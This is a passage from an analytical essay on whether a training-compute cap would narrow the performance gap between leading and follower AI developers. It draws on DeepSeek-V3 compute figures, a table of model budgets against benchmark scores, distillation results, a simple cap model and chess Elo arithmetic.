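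Neither comparison holds training compute fixed. Prices can fall without any gain in training efficiency, so the narrowing at a fixed price is weak evidence of what happens under a training cap. In the comparison at a fixed number of parameters, compute still rises because developers have been training models of a given size on more and more text. Epoch AI found that the number of training tokens per parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. For a model of fixed size, training compute grows at the same rate. Small models therefore used more and more training compute and still didn't clearly catch up, which counts somewhat against the theory. But the largest models' training compute was also rising, and the theory predicts that the gap should widen for several years before it closes.

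### DeepSeek-V3 and followers with small budgets

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model in 2024 while American export controls limited its access to advanced chips. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that V3's final run used 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, while Llama 3.1-405B used 30.84 million on the more powerful H100. The 11-fold advantage mentioned earlier comes from these figures.

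V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, whereas Llama uses all 405 billion. The ratio of 405 to 37 is also about 11, and both models trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, so the mixture-of-experts design can account for most of the saving. Josephson also credits lower-precision arithmetic and a more compact form of attention, but these mainly save time and memory and would save few FLOP under a cap.

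V3's lag depends on the measure. On the Artificial Analysis index used by *How far behind is open-source AI?*, V3 only reached the level of Claude 3 Opus, released 9.8 months earlier. On Cloutier and colleagues' tests it nearly matched GPT-4o, released seven months earlier, and on Epoch AI's index it scored about 4 points above GPT-4o's November version. But the full version of o1, which OpenAI released earlier in the same month as V3, scored over 9 points higher than V3.

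What happened next is more informative, because Epoch AI's data include several models with similar training budgets.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| Qwen3-235B, updated | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 141 |
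| GPT-5 (OpenAI, closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵, a rough guess | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

DeepSeek gained 13 points in 11 months, about as fast as the leaders, with only 27 percent more training compute. This is strong evidence that a follower can keep pace for a year on a nearly fixed training budget. It is weaker evidence about training methods alone, because V3.2 also reasons at length before answering, which uses more compute at run time.

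The last three models in the table come from different Chinese companies, had nearly equal budgets and scored within 2 points of each other. This is consistent with convergence at matched compute. But these companies can study one another because they publish their weights and many of their methods, so the result doesn't show whether a secretive leader would converge with them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a similar budget and scored lower than Qwen3, but OpenAI may have kept its best methods out of a model it was giving away. We still lack a measurement of the best a leading company can do with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

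### Catching up by method, copying or compute

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference. They can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods or train on the leaders' output. Only inventing better methods could take them past the leaders. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect developers with little compute to invent faster, because testing ideas takes compute too.

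Followers can copy leaders quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure system, within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of o1. But a follower must work out the details and complete a training run while the leader keeps advancing. Leaders can also copy followers, especially those that publish their work.

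Distillation gives followers more of an advantage over leaders. When DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's output, the smaller model scored 94.3 percent on a mathematics test, compared with R1's 97.3. On graduate-level science questions it scored 62.1 percent to R1's 71.5. Comparing the models on mathematics alone would therefore exaggerate how much of R1's ability the smaller model gained. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower approach the leaders' general ability with several times less compute, but not ten times less.

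Equal training budgets would remove part of the followers' current disadvantage. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier to training compute, though their data leave out reasoning models and end in March 2025. If that share still held, a cap would close most of today's performance gap by forbidding the leaders' larger runs. This could happen however far developers were from the efficiency ceiling. Developers would still have unequal compute for experiments, and Epoch AI reports that even the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on their final runs.

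### Which effects survive a cap

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of more efficient training. The access effect is that more people can reach a given level of performance, because it costs less. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer who spends the same amount as before gets a better model. When everyone shares the same methods, both effects occur and the biggest spenders stay ahead, unless performance has a ceiling.

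Their model has no cap, but adding one is simple. Let i be the money a developer spends on a run, h the number of FLOP a dollar buys, C the cap, and f the performance that current methods get from a given amount of compute. Then

performance = f(the smaller of h × i and C)

Cheaper chips raise h, which lets developers below the cap train with more compute but only reduces costs for a leader already at the cap. At MIRI's price of about a million dollars for 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer with $100,000 can afford 10²³ FLOP. If the number of FLOP per dollar doubles every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report for AI chips, that developer reaches the cap in about 6.6 years with the same budget.

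Better methods change f, so they still improve the leader's model. Under a cap, the access effect therefore continues for every capability the cap allows, while the performance effect continues at the cap only through better methods and data. If developers shared these, all who could afford a run at the cap would get equal performance. Private methods could still separate them, which Pilz and colleagues treat as an addition to the leaders' main advantage, their larger budgets. The access effect also creates a problem for whoever enforces the cap, because runs too small to report become more capable every year.

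### Computer chess as a test

Public rating lists compare chess engines by matching them against each other on equal hardware with equal time and converting the results into Elo ratings. If limits narrow the gaps between competitors, the top engines' ratings should converge as they approach perfect play, and more of their games should end in draws.

Draws compress the ratings by themselves, however. Elo depends on the average score per game, with a draw counting as half a win. If the stronger engine never loses, its lead can be no larger than this:

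| Share of games drawn | Stronger engine's average score | Measured lead (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 191 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 70 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 35 |
| 98% | 0.51 | 7 |

If two engines draw 90 percent of their games, their ratings will be within 35 points of each other even if one wins every decisive game. Similarly, two unequal models can score 99.0 and 99.5 percent on an easy exam. Organisers of engine contests often start games from unequal positions, with each engine playing both sides in turn, which can make the difference in strength visible again.

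Bunching on a rating list would therefore be weak evidence that the engines had become equally good. A better check would track the same engines for several years in games from both equal and unequal openings. If the gaps shrank in both, the engines would be converging in strength. If they shrank only in games from equal openings, the narrowing would be due to draws rather than to equal strength. The arithmetic shows how large the distortion is, but not whether the top engines have converged.

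Even a clear result would carry over only partly to a training cap. The lists hold playing compute fixed but not training compute, so an engine could lead because its developers had a much larger training budget. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, is also open source, which makes copying far easier than it is among companies that guard their methods. And chess has a best possible result that a weaker player can sometimes force by avoiding mistakes, but a follower in research or business can't secure a draw that way.
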